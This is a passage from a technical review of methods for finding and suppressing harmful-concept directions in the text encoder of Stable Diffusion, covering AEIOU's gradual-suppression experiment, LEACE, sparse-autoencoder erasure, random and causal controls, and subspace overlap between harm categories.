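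The damage an eraser does to unrelated information also affects what we can conclude from an experiment. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from every layer of several language models and measured how much worse they became at predicting text. In LLaMA 7B, the error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with SAL, an older method that does not adjust for correlations between features. Both methods remove all linear information about the concept, so the researchers attribute the gap to collateral damage. They note that SAL alone would have made parts of speech look more important than they are. Similarly, if a crude edit to the harmful direction changes the whole scene in a generated image, the edit may have damaged unrelated information.

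Belrose and colleagues also recommend editing one layer at a time. Changing an early layer alters the hidden states in all the later ones, so an eraser computed from the unedited network may no longer suit them. They fit the eraser for the first layer, apply it, run the edited vectors through the next layer, and then fit the next eraser. Directions computed once from an unedited encoder and applied at many heads together could leave some of the concept behind.

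According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), LEACE removes at most one direction for a concept with only two values, such as harmful or harmless, after rescaling the data so that all directions have equal variance. This makes the means for harmful and harmless prompts equal, but the mean for violent prompts may still differ from the mean for harmless ones. With separate labels for the seven I2P categories and for harmless prompts, LEACE would remove up to seven directions. If the labels are reliable, this is a more principled way to choose the size of a subspace than picking k by hand.

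*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that the guarantee has limits even for linear scores, because a score with equal means for both groups can still tend to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. Suppose nine out of ten harmful prompts score 1, the tenth scores −9, and every harmless prompt scores 0. Both groups average 0, yet a harmful prompt outranks a harmless one 90% of the time. The denoiser is also nonlinear, so it may respond to combinations of features that no linear classifier can use. The final picture can therefore still be harmful after perfect linear erasure.

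### Which direction did AEIOU use?

Wang and colleagues say that they obtain the direction for each attention head with LDA, and their formula for u is the one given above. But they print S as

S = Σ‖c − μ‖²

where c is the head's contribution for one prompt, μ is the mean of that prompt's group, and the sum runs over both groups. A sum of squared lengths is a single number. Dividing the mean difference by a number changes its length but not its direction, and the harm score divides by the length of u anyway. Read literally, AEIOU uses the mean difference. Standard LDA uses the matrix

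S = Σ (c − μ)(c − μ)ᵀ

and this fits better with the aims that Wang and colleagues state, which are to push the average scores of the two groups apart while keeping the scores within each group close together. The printed formula may simply be a slip.

In the matrix version, this matrix has no ordinary inverse. Each head's contribution is a vector of 768 numbers, but a head in CLIP-L works internally with only 64, so its contributions vary in at most 64 dimensions however many prompts we use. With ten training prompts, they vary within the groups in at most eight dimensions. Any program that computes LDA here has to work around this, for example by adding a term like Sadeghi and Becker's λI, but the printed formula has no such term. So "LDA" could refer to a range of directions, some close to the mean difference.

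This hardly affects AEIOU's accuracy as a detector, which Wang and colleagues measured directly, but it matters more for their suppression experiment. At full strength (β = 1), the harm score is zero whichever direction they used. Removing the mean-difference direction also removes the average difference between the two groups at that head, whereas removing the LDA direction probably leaves some of it, which might explain why a picture still looks harmful.

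### Learning the features instead

All the methods so far start from labelled prompts. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions without labels, and researchers then look for the entries that matter for a concept. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used one on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4 in a method called Interpret then Deactivate.

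Their autoencoder takes the hidden state e of one token after a given layer and computes

z = TopK(W_enc(e − b))

ê = W_dec z + b

The vector z has many more entries than e, but TopK sets all except the K largest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so ê reconstructs the hidden state as a sum of a few feature directions plus a fixed offset b. Training makes ê as close to e as possible. As in LEACE, reading and editing use different vectors, with a row of W_enc measuring how active a feature is and a column of W_dec giving what the feature adds.

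To erase a concept, Tian and colleagues:

1. run its words through the autoencoder and list the most active features;
2. make the same kind of list for a set of ordinary concepts that they want to keep, and cross out every feature that appears on both lists;
3. multiply the activity of the remaining features by a scaling factor whenever they occur, and rebuild the hidden state.

The second step addresses entanglement. "Nudity" and "person" both activate features related to the human body, and a mean difference between nude and non-human pictures would include those features. Removing them from the direction should keep people in the pictures. However, this step protects only the ordinary concepts on its list, and it can't separate harmful from harmless meaning within a single feature.

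For nudity, the researchers selected features with four words and generated pictures from the I2P prompts. An automatic detector found 18 exposed body parts, compared with a total of 743 for the unedited model. On ordinary MSCOCO captions, the match between picture and text fell only slightly, from a CLIP score of 31.02 to 30.42. In another test, they erased 50 celebrities at once. A face recogniser then identified none of them, but still identified 100 other celebrities in 89% of their pictures.

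The method's good results on ordinary prompts may come as much from a test that limits which prompts are edited as from the choice of features. The autoencoder rebuilds hidden states imperfectly, which could harm ordinary pictures. Tian and colleagues found that its error was smaller for the target concepts than for other text, so if the error is above a threshold, the program discards the rebuilt vector and passes on the original. Many ordinary prompts therefore go through unedited. To separate the two effects, one could turn off the test and compare the learned features with a mean difference from matched pairs, using the same prompts and seeds.

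## What happens to the picture as the harmful direction is gradually suppressed?

Wang and colleagues designed AEIOU as a detector, but they also used its directions for a gradual-suppression experiment on Stable Diffusion v1.4.

### The procedure

For a single prompt, the experiment runs as follows:

1. Run the prompt through the text encoder. In each layer, take what each attention head is about to add to each token's vector.
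2. Compute the harm score of that contribution along the head's own harmful direction.
3. Subtract a fraction β of the score along that direction.
4. Add the twelve edited contributions together, let the rest of the layer run as usual, and move on to the next layer.
5. After the last layer, pass the edited conditioning embedding to the denoiser and generate a picture.
6. Raise β a little and start again.

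The formula for the third step is

ĉ = c − β · score(c) · u/‖u‖

where c is one head's contribution at one token and u is that head's harmful direction.

The detector uses only the end-of-text token, and all 144 directions come from hidden states at that token. An edit has to change the other tokens too, because the denoiser receives a vector for every token. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that all tokens share the end-of-text token's feature space, so that a direction representing harm at the end-of-text token also represents harm at "woman" or "gloves".

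That is a strong assumption, and it looks weakest at the start marker. Because of the causal mask, the start marker can draw only on itself, so its hidden states are the same for every prompt and can't contain anything harmful. Its projection onto a head's direction will still rarely be exactly zero. If "all tokens" includes the start marker, the edit changes its vector anyway, and by the same amount for a violent prompt as for a prompt about a garden. Later tokens can draw on the start marker, so the change can spread. (This follows from the formula and the mask. Nobody has measured how large the effect is.)

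Wang and colleagues number the tokens from the start marker to the end-of-text marker, so it is unclear whether they also edited the filler tokens. If they didn't, the filler tokens would draw on the weakened vectors in later layers, but in the first layer they would copy from the harmful word's original starting vector.

The same kind of subtraction also works inside the denoiser, where researchers don't have to use a direction taken from another token. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the output of the cross-attention layers. The method computes a separate direction for each layer and denoising step, using pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, and then scores every patch of the picture. The scores for the cartoon dog Snoopy were high in the patches where Snoopy was taking shape and low everywhere in pictures of Pikachu or an ordinary dog. AEIOU's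 assumption needs a similar check on individual tokens.

### The arithmetic

If hidden states had only two numbers, the harmful direction could be (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The state (4, 3) has a harm score of 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8. At β = 0.5, the edit subtracts 2.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, 1.92), which leaves (2.56, 1.08). The state (1, −2) has a score of 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so it starts on the harmless side.

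| β | First state | Its score | Second state | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 3) | 4.8 | (1, −2) | −1 |
| 0.5 | (2.56, 1.08) | 2.4 | (1.3, −1.6) | −0.5 |
| 0.68 | (2.04, 0.39) | 1.54 | (1.41, −1.46) | −0.32 |
| 1 | (1.12, −0.84) | 0 | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 |

Every score, positive or negative, shrinks to (1 − β) times its original value. Negative scores therefore rise towards zero, which moves tokens that were already harmless towards the harmful side. In "a surgeon with blood on her gloves", the word "surgeon" might have a negative score at some heads because it makes the scene medical. Full suppression would remove this evidence of harmlessness along with the evidence of harm. I infer this effect from the formula; Wang and colleagues do not report it.

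Later methods avoid it. Gaintseva and colleagues replace the score with max(score, 0), so the edit leaves states with negative scores, such as (1, −2), unchanged. *SHIFT* (2026), which steers newer generators, sets the strength of its edit according to the similarity between the prompt and the concept. It also treats negative similarities as zero, and it caps high ones so that strongly harmful prompts don't receive an edit large enough to spoil the picture. Clipping at zero doesn't protect every harmless state, because, as *RASteer* (2026) points out, the edit still changes concepts that researchers want to keep if those concepts have a positive score.

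Wang and colleagues say that in theory a positive score marks a harmful prompt and a negative score marks a harmless one. In practice, their best thresholds were offset from zero by 1% to 3%, depending on the encoder. If zero is the boundary, then β = 1 moves a harmful state exactly to the boundary. The state becomes neutral on that head but does not come to resemble the state of a typical harmless prompt. Raising β to 1.2 would move the first state onto the harmless side, with a score of −0.96, but it would also raise the second state's score to +0.2, pushing a harmless token onto the harmful side.

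The threshold also applies to the average over all heads. One head's real boundary could lie at +2 and another's at −2, and the average would still be near zero. Setting both scores to zero would then push one head well onto the harmless side and leave the other on the harmful side. This too is an inference, but it is a reason not to assume that β = 1 removes all the harmful meaning.

### What the edit does not touch

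The formula changes only what the attention heads add to a token's vector. The starting vector of "blood" passes through all twelve layers unedited. The MLPs receive edited input but can still add a harmful component. At β = 1, the harm score is therefore zero for each head's contribution, but not necessarily for the hidden state as a whole.

Each head has its own harmful direction, so the heads' combined output can still contain some of what the edit removes from each head. Suppose head A contributes (3, 1) and its harmful direction is (1, 0), while head B contributes (2, 4) and its harmful direction is (0, 1). Full suppression changes the contributions to (0, 1) and (2, 0). Each head now scores zero on its own direction, but the sum is (2, 1), which still has a component of 2 along head A's direction. That component comes from head B, where the edit removes only the part along (0, 1).

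The printed formula also leaves unclear whether the program recomputes each head's score after editing earlier layers. Weakening the first layer changes the input to the second, so the second layer's heads will have different scores from those in an unedited run. If the program recomputes each score from the edited input, β = 1 sets it to zero as intended. If it reuses the scores from the unedited run, it can subtract too much. For example, a head whose score has already dropped from 4.8 to 3 would end at −1.8 after the program subtracts the original 4.8. Recomputing seems the more natural reading, since Wang and colleagues recombine the edited heads to calculate each layer's output.

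Other researchers edit the accumulated hidden state at one layer of the same encoder, using features from sparse autoencoders instead of a single direction per head. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026) edits layer 9, and *Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) edits layer 10. An edit at one late layer is easier to interpret because only a few layers remain that could restore what it removed. AEIOU has the advantage of acting throughout the encoder, before the harmful meaning has spread to other tokens.

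### One sexual prompt and one violent prompt

Wang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a short prompt for a beautiful nude woman. As β rises, she turns away from the viewer, then covers herself with her hands, and finally appears only from the shoulders up. Every picture still shows a woman, and nothing in it contradicts the prompt.

The picture changes unevenly as β increases. Its overall structure stays the same from β = 0 to β = 0.68. After a slight further increase, the picture changes a great deal but still matches the prompt. Wang and colleagues mention several such abrupt transitions and say they deserve further study.

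The long stable stretch suggests the seed stayed fixed. It also means the edit can remove about two thirds of the score at every head without rearranging the picture. Turning away, covering up and moving to a close-up all change the pose or framing, so most of the concealment probably happens in the last third of the range. The word "gradual" fits the order of the pictures better than the size of the changes between them.

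The harmlessness of the last picture doesn't prove that the encoder's output has lost the harmful meaning. The picture is a head-and-shoulders portrait, harmless because of where the frame ends, and it would fit a clothed woman just as well as a nude one. The conditioning embedding may no longer encode nudity, so the denoiser has drawn an ordinary portrait. Or some of the harmful meaning may remain, too weak to determine the body but still compatible with bare shoulders.

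In the violent example, blood gradually turns into something that looks like oil stains. Marks are still visible at β = 1, so setting every head's score to zero does not remove everything that made the original picture violent. The result could still be called a success, because an oil stain is harmless and the rest of the request survives. The marks may remain because the starting vector of the word for blood is not edited, or because the direction captures the substance but not the splashed shape. An LDA direction, if AEIOU used one, could also leave a remainder.

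Suppressing harmless concepts can produce similar substitutions. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) suppresses concepts in the image generator's attention features. When it suppresses "man" in one picture, a woman replaces him. A picture of a person still needs a person in it, so weakening one option makes room for a similar one. Nothing has to replace a stethoscope, which disappears when suppressed. The oil-like stains could have a similar origin, if the prompt or the partly formed picture still leads the generator to draw dark marks on a surface.

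### A hundred prompts

Two chosen examples can't show how often this happens, so Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 100 harmful prompts. At each β, they counted the harmful pictures and measured the CLIP score between pictures and prompts. The number of harmful pictures fell progressively as β rose. The CLIP score also fell but stayed close to its original level. They take this to mean that the edit reduces harmful meaning and preserves most of the rest.

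The smooth decline in the number of harmful pictures is little evidence that individual pictures change smoothly. Suppose 87 pictures are harmful at the start, and each becomes harmless in a single jump, with the jumps spread evenly between β = 0.3 and β = 0.9. The count would then fall by 14 or 15 for every 0.1 increase in β, and the curve would look gradual. The curve is therefore compatible with the abrupt transition in the sexual example.

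The CLIP score is also hard to interpret because the prompt it uses still contains the harmful request. If the edit removed all the harm and nothing else, the score should still drop somewhat, since the picture would no longer match the whole prompt. A small drop could mean that the edit removed only the harmful part, but it could also mean that some harm remains or that the score depends mostly on the main subject. Scoring each picture against only the harmless part of its prompt would be more informative. For the sexual example, that part could be "a beautiful woman".

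It is also uncertain what kinds of harm the curves cover. Wang and colleagues call the 100 prompts a random selection, but 87 of them gave harmful pictures before any edit, more than one would expect from the full collection. About 59% of the harmful prompts in that collection, counting those designed to evade filters, come from I2P, and Schramowski and colleagues reported that I2P prompts gave harmful pictures only 39% of the time. Even if all the prompts from other sources gave harmful pictures, a random hundred should give about 64. The selection was probably more explicit than the collection as a whole, unless the two studies used very different standards for "harmful".

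According to an ethics statement in one version of the paper, the researchers limited the pictures they judged by hand to potentially sexual content, leaving out categories such as violence and hate to avoid distress. If that applies to these 100 prompts, the curves are mainly evidence about nudity. Suppression might affect violent images differently, as the marks that remained in the violent example suggest.

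### Deleting words instead

The same 100 prompts allow a comparison with a much simpler intervention, which is to find the harmful words and delete them. To rank the words, Wang and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between each token's contribution at a head and that head's harmful direction:

similarity = ⟨c, u⟩ / (‖c‖ · ‖u‖)

This is the harm score divided by the length of c, so a token can't rank highly just because its vector is long. But a token can still rank highly because of the words around it. In "a surgeon with blood on her gloves", the hidden state for "gloves" may look harmful only because it includes information from "blood". The method therefore uses the attention weights to trace each similarity back to the tokens it came from. The weights give this directly for the first layer. For deeper layers, the researchers approximate it by multiplying the attention maps of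 successive layers, then average the results over all the heads.

The researchers deleted tokens in the order of this ranking and compared the effect with deleting tokens at random. The ranked deletions lowered the harm score faster. They also reduced the number of prompts that produced harmful pictures from 87 out of 100 to 5.

This result gives some support to the assumption that all tokens share one feature space. The ranking applies the end-of-text directions to every token, and if those directions meant nothing at other positions, the ranking should have had trouble picking out the words that mattered. The support is limited because a ranking can be useful even if the scores behind it are distorted. To find "naked" in a short prompt, the method only has to score it above "a" and "beautiful", whereas subtracting the right amount from every token requires much more accurate scores.

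Deletion and gradual suppression have different side effects. After a deletion, the encoder still processes ordinary text, so its output vectors stay close to the kind the denoiser was trained on. But Wang and colleagues note that deletion significantly disrupts the prompt's original intent, and they developed the gradual edit to avoid this. The damage must vary between prompts. Deleting one word from the sexual example leaves "a beautiful woman", which still works as a prompt, while deleting "blood" from the sentence about the surgeon leaves a broken phrase and a different scene.

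Deleting words is also a less precise test of where harmful meaning is represented than gradual suppression. It shows that the deleted words were necessary for most of the harmful pictures, which is unsurprising if the prompts were explicit. It can't show whether the harmful part of a word's meaning can be separated from the rest, because it removes the whole word. Gradual suppression tests this, as long as the edited vectors are still meaningful inputs for the denoiser.

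### Is the harm part of the picture's structure?

Wang and colleagues conclude from the edited pictures that harmful meaning in the hidden states is "highly editable", since weakening it makes the pictures less harmful without losing the subject. They also conclude that the harm is embedded in the structure of the image, because the picture keeps its structure through much of the suppression and then has to change it to become harmless.

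There is reasonably good evidence that harmfulness can be edited in a narrow sense. Changing the hidden states along these directions changes how harmful the picture is, which AEIOU's accuracy as a detector could not show. But the edit does not affect harm alone, since the woman's pose and the framing also changed, although nothing in the prompt required either change.

The examples don't fully support the conclusion about structure. It is plausible for a full-length nude, because the pose and framing determine what the viewer sees. In the violent example, the reported change is in what the stains are made of, and this kind of harm could fade without a change in composition. The text encoder's later layers or the denoiser could also cause a sudden change of structure, even if harm and composition have no special link.

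Other graded edits suggest that a new composition is not inevitable. Kim and Ghadiyaram encode words for the unwanted concept with a sparse autoencoder, multiply the resulting features by a negative number λ, and add the decoded vector to the prompt's hidden states:

x′ = x + W_dec(λ · ENC(x_C))

Here x stands for the prompt's hidden states, x_C for those of the concept words, and ENC and W_dec are the two halves of the autoencoder. Unlike in AEIOU's edit, the added vector doesn't depend on how harmful the prompt is. The paper shows pictures from the image generator FLUX at several strengths, with λ from 0 to around −0.3. It also reports that in Stable Diffusion v1.4 the method removes the intended concept while keeping the overall structure and style. In the violent examples, the blood disappears.

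*Orthogonal Negative Guidance* shows a similar pattern. As the suppression grows stronger, a city park gradually loses its greenery until little or none is left, but it remains a city park. These are selected examples from methods that edit different vectors, so they don't refute the claim about structure, but they make it less likely that suppressing a concept generally has to end in a jump. Greenery can thin out gradually, whereas it is harder to make a fully visible body slightly less nude without clothing it, turning it or moving the frame.

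Image quality further limits both conclusions. Wang and colleagues warn that their edit takes the conditioning embedding outside its normal distribution and often lowers image quality. They therefore offer it as a way to study how the encoder represents harm, and say that it can't be used directly to erase concepts. The disturbance can be large; in the worked example, full suppression shortens the state (4, 3) from a length of 5 to 1.4. A real head's contribution varies in many more dimensions and would usually lose a smaller share of its length, but the edit repeats the operation at 144 heads and at every token.

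The edit by Kim and Ghadiyaram seems to degrade the pictures less. On harmless MSCOCO captions, at one chosen edit strength, the CLIP score fell only from 31.3 to 30.8. FID, which measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from real photographs, rose from 16.71 to 18.67. These figures are not directly comparable with AEIOU's pictures, which were generated from harmful prompts at high β.

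If a picture becomes distorted enough, a judge may no longer recognise anything harmful in it, and it will count as a success for the edit. This could explain some of the decline over the 100 prompts, because the curves combine pictures that became harmless with pictures that may only have become hard to read. It is less of a concern for the sexual example, where the final picture is still recognisably a woman and follows the prompt.

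## What can the edited images prove about the text encoder?

Wang and colleagues treat their edited pictures as evidence of how CLIP represents harm. Such pictures could support three different claims:

1. The edit changes the picture. Comparing pictures with a fixed seed is enough to show this.
2. The direction carries harmful meaning. Researchers have to show that other edits of the same size don't have the same effect, and that the edit acts on harmful prompts in particular.
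3. The unedited model uses this direction to draw harmful pictures. Researchers also have to rule out that the edit works by pushing the network into a state it never reaches on its own.

The suppression experiment supports the first claim well. Most of what we know about testing the other two comes from language models.

### Would a random edit do the same?

Any large enough change to a network's hidden states will disturb its output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) controlled for this in *Amnesic Probing*, when they tested whether BERT, an early language model, uses grammatical information to predict words. They trained a linear classifier to read a grammatical property from the hidden states, projected out the directions it relied on, and repeated this until a new classifier did little better than chance. As a control, they separately removed the same number of random directions.

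| Property | Classifier accuracy | Directions removed | Words predicted correctly, unedited | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (noun, verb and so on) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relations between words | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

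Removing part-of-speech information lowers BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses it. A classifier can also detect where a phrase starts quite well, but removing that information doesn't hurt word prediction, so BERT doesn't seem to use it when predicting words. Removing grammatical relations lowers accuracy the most, but this is much weaker evidence, because removing 738 random directions out of 768 ruins the predictions too.

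The original removal method is part of the problem. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test for three properties, and for two of them random removal did more damage than targeted removal. They then projected out mean differences, which for grammatical relations meant removing 41 directions rather than 779. Accuracy fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% when they removed 41 random directions. BERT had been using the information, but the original method did too much general damage to show it. AEIOU's edit could have the same problem.

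The random control is especially important with image generators. *CADS* (2023) adds random noise to the conditioning vector to make pictures more varied, because those made with strong guidance tend to have similar compositions. *DiverseVAR* (2025) reports a similar benefit from noisy text embeddings in an autoregressive image generator. The comparison is loose, because both methods reduce the noise as generation proceeds, whereas AEIOU's edit stays constant. Still, a meaningless edit can evidently produce a new composition, so the woman's change of pose in the sexual example is not by itself evidence that the edited direction has anything to do with nudity.

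A fair random control takes some care. Simply projecting out a random direction would be too weak. In the 64 dimensions available to a head, a random direction typically captures only about an eighth of a vector's length (1/√64). The control should instead subtract as much as the harm edit does:

ĉ = c − β · score(c) · r

where r is a random direction of length one, drawn from the space the head can write to.

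Even then, equal steps at each head don't guarantee an equal total. If the twelve heads in a layer each move a token's vector by one unit in the same direction, it moves twelve units. If the directions are random, the steps partly cancel and it moves only about 3.5 units. The harmful directions of different heads may well be partly aligned, which would make the harm edit larger overall. Researchers should therefore measure how far the final conditioning embedding has moved and scale the random edit until the distances match. The mean and variance of the embeddings are also worth matching. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) notes that noise changes both, which can make generation unstable when the noise is large, so its method partly rescales the embeddings.

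### Is the effect specific to harm?

A random direction has no particular meaning, so if removing the harmful direction has a larger effect, that shows only that the harmful direction matters more than noise. Removing any real concept might also have a larger effect. A second control therefore removes an unrelated concept, such as "outdoors", from the same prompts with an edit of the same total size. If the woman also turns away when "outdoors" is removed, her turning away is not specific to nudity.

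A third control applies the harm edit to harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues give a suitable matched pair to show how similar harmful and harmless prompts can be. In both, a woman stands on a beach facing the sea, but in the harmful version she is naked. The harmless prompt can be edited in two ways. Letting the formula set the size of the edit shows what it would do in practice, and the change should be small if the harmless prompt's scores are near zero. Making the edit as large as the one for the harmful prompt shows whether the direction affects how people and beaches look in general.

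Researchers also need many seeds, because a sudden change of pose with only one seed could be a peculiarity of that starting noise. Several unedited images of the same prompt show how much pose and framing vary without an edit, so researchers can judge the edited images against that variation.

Wang and colleagues do not report controls for the edited pictures that use random directions, unrelated concepts, harmless prompts, repeated seeds or edits matched in total size. They say they did not explore directions for other concepts. Their word-deletion experiment has a random baseline for the harm scores, but no such baseline for the fall in the number of harmful pictures.

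I still think the second claim is probably true, at least in a weak form. I would be surprised if a random edit turned blood into something like oil stains but left the man's face recognisable. But this judgement rests on a chosen example, and a random-direction control on the same 100 prompts would be far better evidence.

The harmful direction itself can also be checked by repeating the analysis on an untrained network, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends. The paper shows that a simple classifier can read the sentiment of film reviews, to some extent, from a BERT model with random weights. For AEIOU, the check would mean computing harmful directions in a randomly initialised CLIP encoder. If the detector still worked well, much of its accuracy would come from differences in the prompts' words rather than from anything CLIP had learned about harm.

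### Does the unedited model use the direction?

An edit can have exactly the expected effect and still mislead us about how the network normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers and then an output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

The first number has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. The third carries x through.

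Now apply AEIOU's kind of suppression along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves the third number alone. The score is x/√2, so the edited state is (x − βx/2, −βx/2, x), and the output is

y = 2 · (−βx/2) + x = (1 − β)x

If x were the amount of blood in the prompt and y the amount in the picture, the blood would fade smoothly and vanish at β = 1, but the third number would still hold all of x. The edit reads x from the disconnected number and uses it to push the dormant number to values it never normally takes.

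Makelov and colleagues' own experiments use patching, which copies the component along a direction from one input's hidden state into another's. In GPT-2, they studied sentences in which one of two named people gives the other something, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. They searched one MLP layer for a direction whose patching would make the model favour the wrong name. The best direction reduced its preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. But patching the whole layer slightly strengthened that preference, by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. They call this an "interpretability illusion". A direction in the accumulated hidden state passed the same test, with effects of 140.7% before and 127.5% after. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

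Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label. They show that the third number in the tiny network, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, also fails the test. Patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 should give an output of 5, but without the disconnected part the output is only 1.8. They also note that the GPT-2 direction changed the model's actual answer in just 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had defended their gentler measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so shifting the preference by half is significant.

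The reply is convincing about the test but doesn't solve the underlying problem. In the tiny network, the first and third numbers are normally equal, so suppressing the third alone also produces a state that never occurs naturally. Suppressing along (1, 0, 1), the direction that a mean difference between large and small inputs would give, keeps them equal.

That is somewhat reassuring about AEIOU, which computes its directions from differences between prompts. GPT-2's misleading direction, by contrast, came from a search for whatever changed the output. But an LDA direction can include features on which harmful and harmless prompts don't differ on average, like redness in the earlier example. AEIOU also applies directions from the end-of-text token to other tokens, whose hidden states may hardly vary along those directions in normal use.

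Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common interventions, including patching along a mean difference, push hidden states outside their natural distribution. This is harmless if later layers ignore the change, and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that the network doesn't normally use. Using such pathways is acceptable when the goal is only to control the output, but not when it is to explain how the unedited model works.

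Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tried to tell the two cases apart. They planted hidden pathways in four language models that stayed inactive on every test prompt, so they knew which interventions had used them. Among interventions that gave the expected answer, the distance to the nearest natural state did not show which successes were misleading. On a pronoun task, it identified them with a score of 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance, because the misleading successes tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine ones.

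A better test reran the model with later units restricted to the ranges they had in natural runs with the same answer. It then measured how much of the effect disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when a planted pathway pushed individual units out of range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range units. This is encouraging, but the test would have missed nearly all pathways that stay within range.

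Wang and colleagues' warning that edited embeddings leave their usual distribution doesn't settle whether CLIP uses their directions. In Stable Diffusion, researchers could restrict units in the later encoder layers and the denoiser to the ranges they have during ordinary, harmless generations. If the edited picture became harmful again, the edit had probably worked through an unusual pathway. Researchers could also replace a harmful prompt's scores with those from a matched harmless prompt, rather than setting them to zero. Copying the harmful prompt's scores into the harmless one would show whether they are enough to make its picture harmful.

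A failed edit is also ambiguous, because a network may produce the same result in several independent ways. The marks that remain in the violent example therefore don't prove that the edited heads were unimportant. The image also depends on more than the encoder. *AEGIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that harmful-looking imagery can emerge during denoising even when the wording is harmless.

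### Judging the pictures

Even good controls depend on how researchers measure the pictures. The CLIP score measures how close a picture and a prompt are in the pooled embeddings of CLIP, which belongs to the same family of models as the encoder under study. Harmful and harmless prompts can have similar pooled embeddings, as the two beach prompts do, so the score may barely change when an edit removes nudity. It could miss the loss of other content for the same reason.

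The score also compares the edited picture with the prompt, not with the unedited picture. A prompt for a beautiful nude woman doesn't specify her pose or identity, so a picture of a different woman facing the other way could score just as well. To detect such changes, researchers would have to compare the edited and unedited pictures, with separate measures for pose, layout and identity.

Harm classifiers have a different weakness, since they may mistake a distorted picture for a safe one. When Wang and colleagues tested prompts designed to evade filters, a classifier and a panel of three people gave similar results. On an unprotected model, the classifier counted 79% and 48% of two kinds of prompt as successful, and the people counted 75% and 46%. But those pictures came from unedited embeddings, so the agreement may not hold for pictures that the edit has degraded.

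*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) uses a more careful procedure for models that generate both text and images. An AI judge sees the edited and unedited outputs unlabeled and in random order. For emotion, it must pick the happier output in half the trials and the sadder one in the other half, so a judge that always picked the odd-looking picture would be right only about half the time. The judge's agreement with human raters was 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers scored output quality separately.

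When testing for harm, researchers could randomly ask the judge either which picture is more violent or which is more peaceful. The judge might choose a blurred picture as the more peaceful one, so researchers would still need the separate quality score.

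## Can harmful meaning be removed without changing harmless meaning?

Even if the harmful direction passed every control and the unedited model used it to generate harmful images, removing it could still damage harmless meaning. Researchers call this entanglement, but they use the word for several different problems.

Wang and colleagues say that harmful information becomes entangled with harmless content in the pooled embedding, the vector that summarizes a prompt, so they read individual attention heads instead.

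Harmful concepts can also share directions with harmless concepts in other prompts. "Stabbing" and "surgery" both involve blades and wounds, so an edit that weakens "stabbing" may also weaken "surgery".

Finally, harm can be tied to a picture's composition. Gong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say in *DSS* that sensitive attributes are often entangled with identity, layout, style and pose. Even if the encoder kept nudity completely separate from everything else in a prompt, the denoiser might still have to change the pose to draw the same woman clothed.

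Wang and colleagues and Park and colleagues seem to contradict each other because they tested different things. Wang and colleagues call the meaning of a prompt "highly editable". They edited harmful prompts and checked whether the rest of the same prompt survived. Park and colleagues conclude that harmful meaning is too entangled with safety-adjacent meaning for any fixed edit to remove it selectively. They applied one edit to everything and measured the damage to harmless terms. Editing along one direction could remove the blood from a violent picture and leave the man's face intact, but still damage the image for a harmless prompt about surgery.

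### Do different kinds of harm share directions?

Some safeguards remove one fixed subspace from every prompt, which works best if different kinds of harm share a few directions. To check whether they do, Park and colleagues had a language model write 30 harmful words or short phrases for each of the seven I2P categories. They computed the phrases' pooled embeddings with the text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4 and used singular value decomposition to find each category's leading directions.

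They compared the resulting subspaces by their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle that remains among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. Two walls that meet in the corner of a room share a vertical line but are otherwise perpendicular, so their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees. In general,

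θⱼ = arccos σⱼ(UᵀV)

where the columns of U and V are perpendicular directions of length one that span the two subspaces, and σⱼ is the j-th singular value of UᵀV.

Park and colleagues also report an overlap score, the average of cos² θⱼ. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. These are the averages for subspaces of 4 to 12 directions:

| Subspaces compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
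| Different categories of harm | 0.028 |
| Unrelated harmless categories | 0.021 |
| Different groups of dog breeds | 0.076 |

Random subspaces of this size would overlap by about 0.01. The subspaces for hate and self-harm overlap only slightly more than those for two unrelated harmless topics, and much less than those for terriers and hounds.

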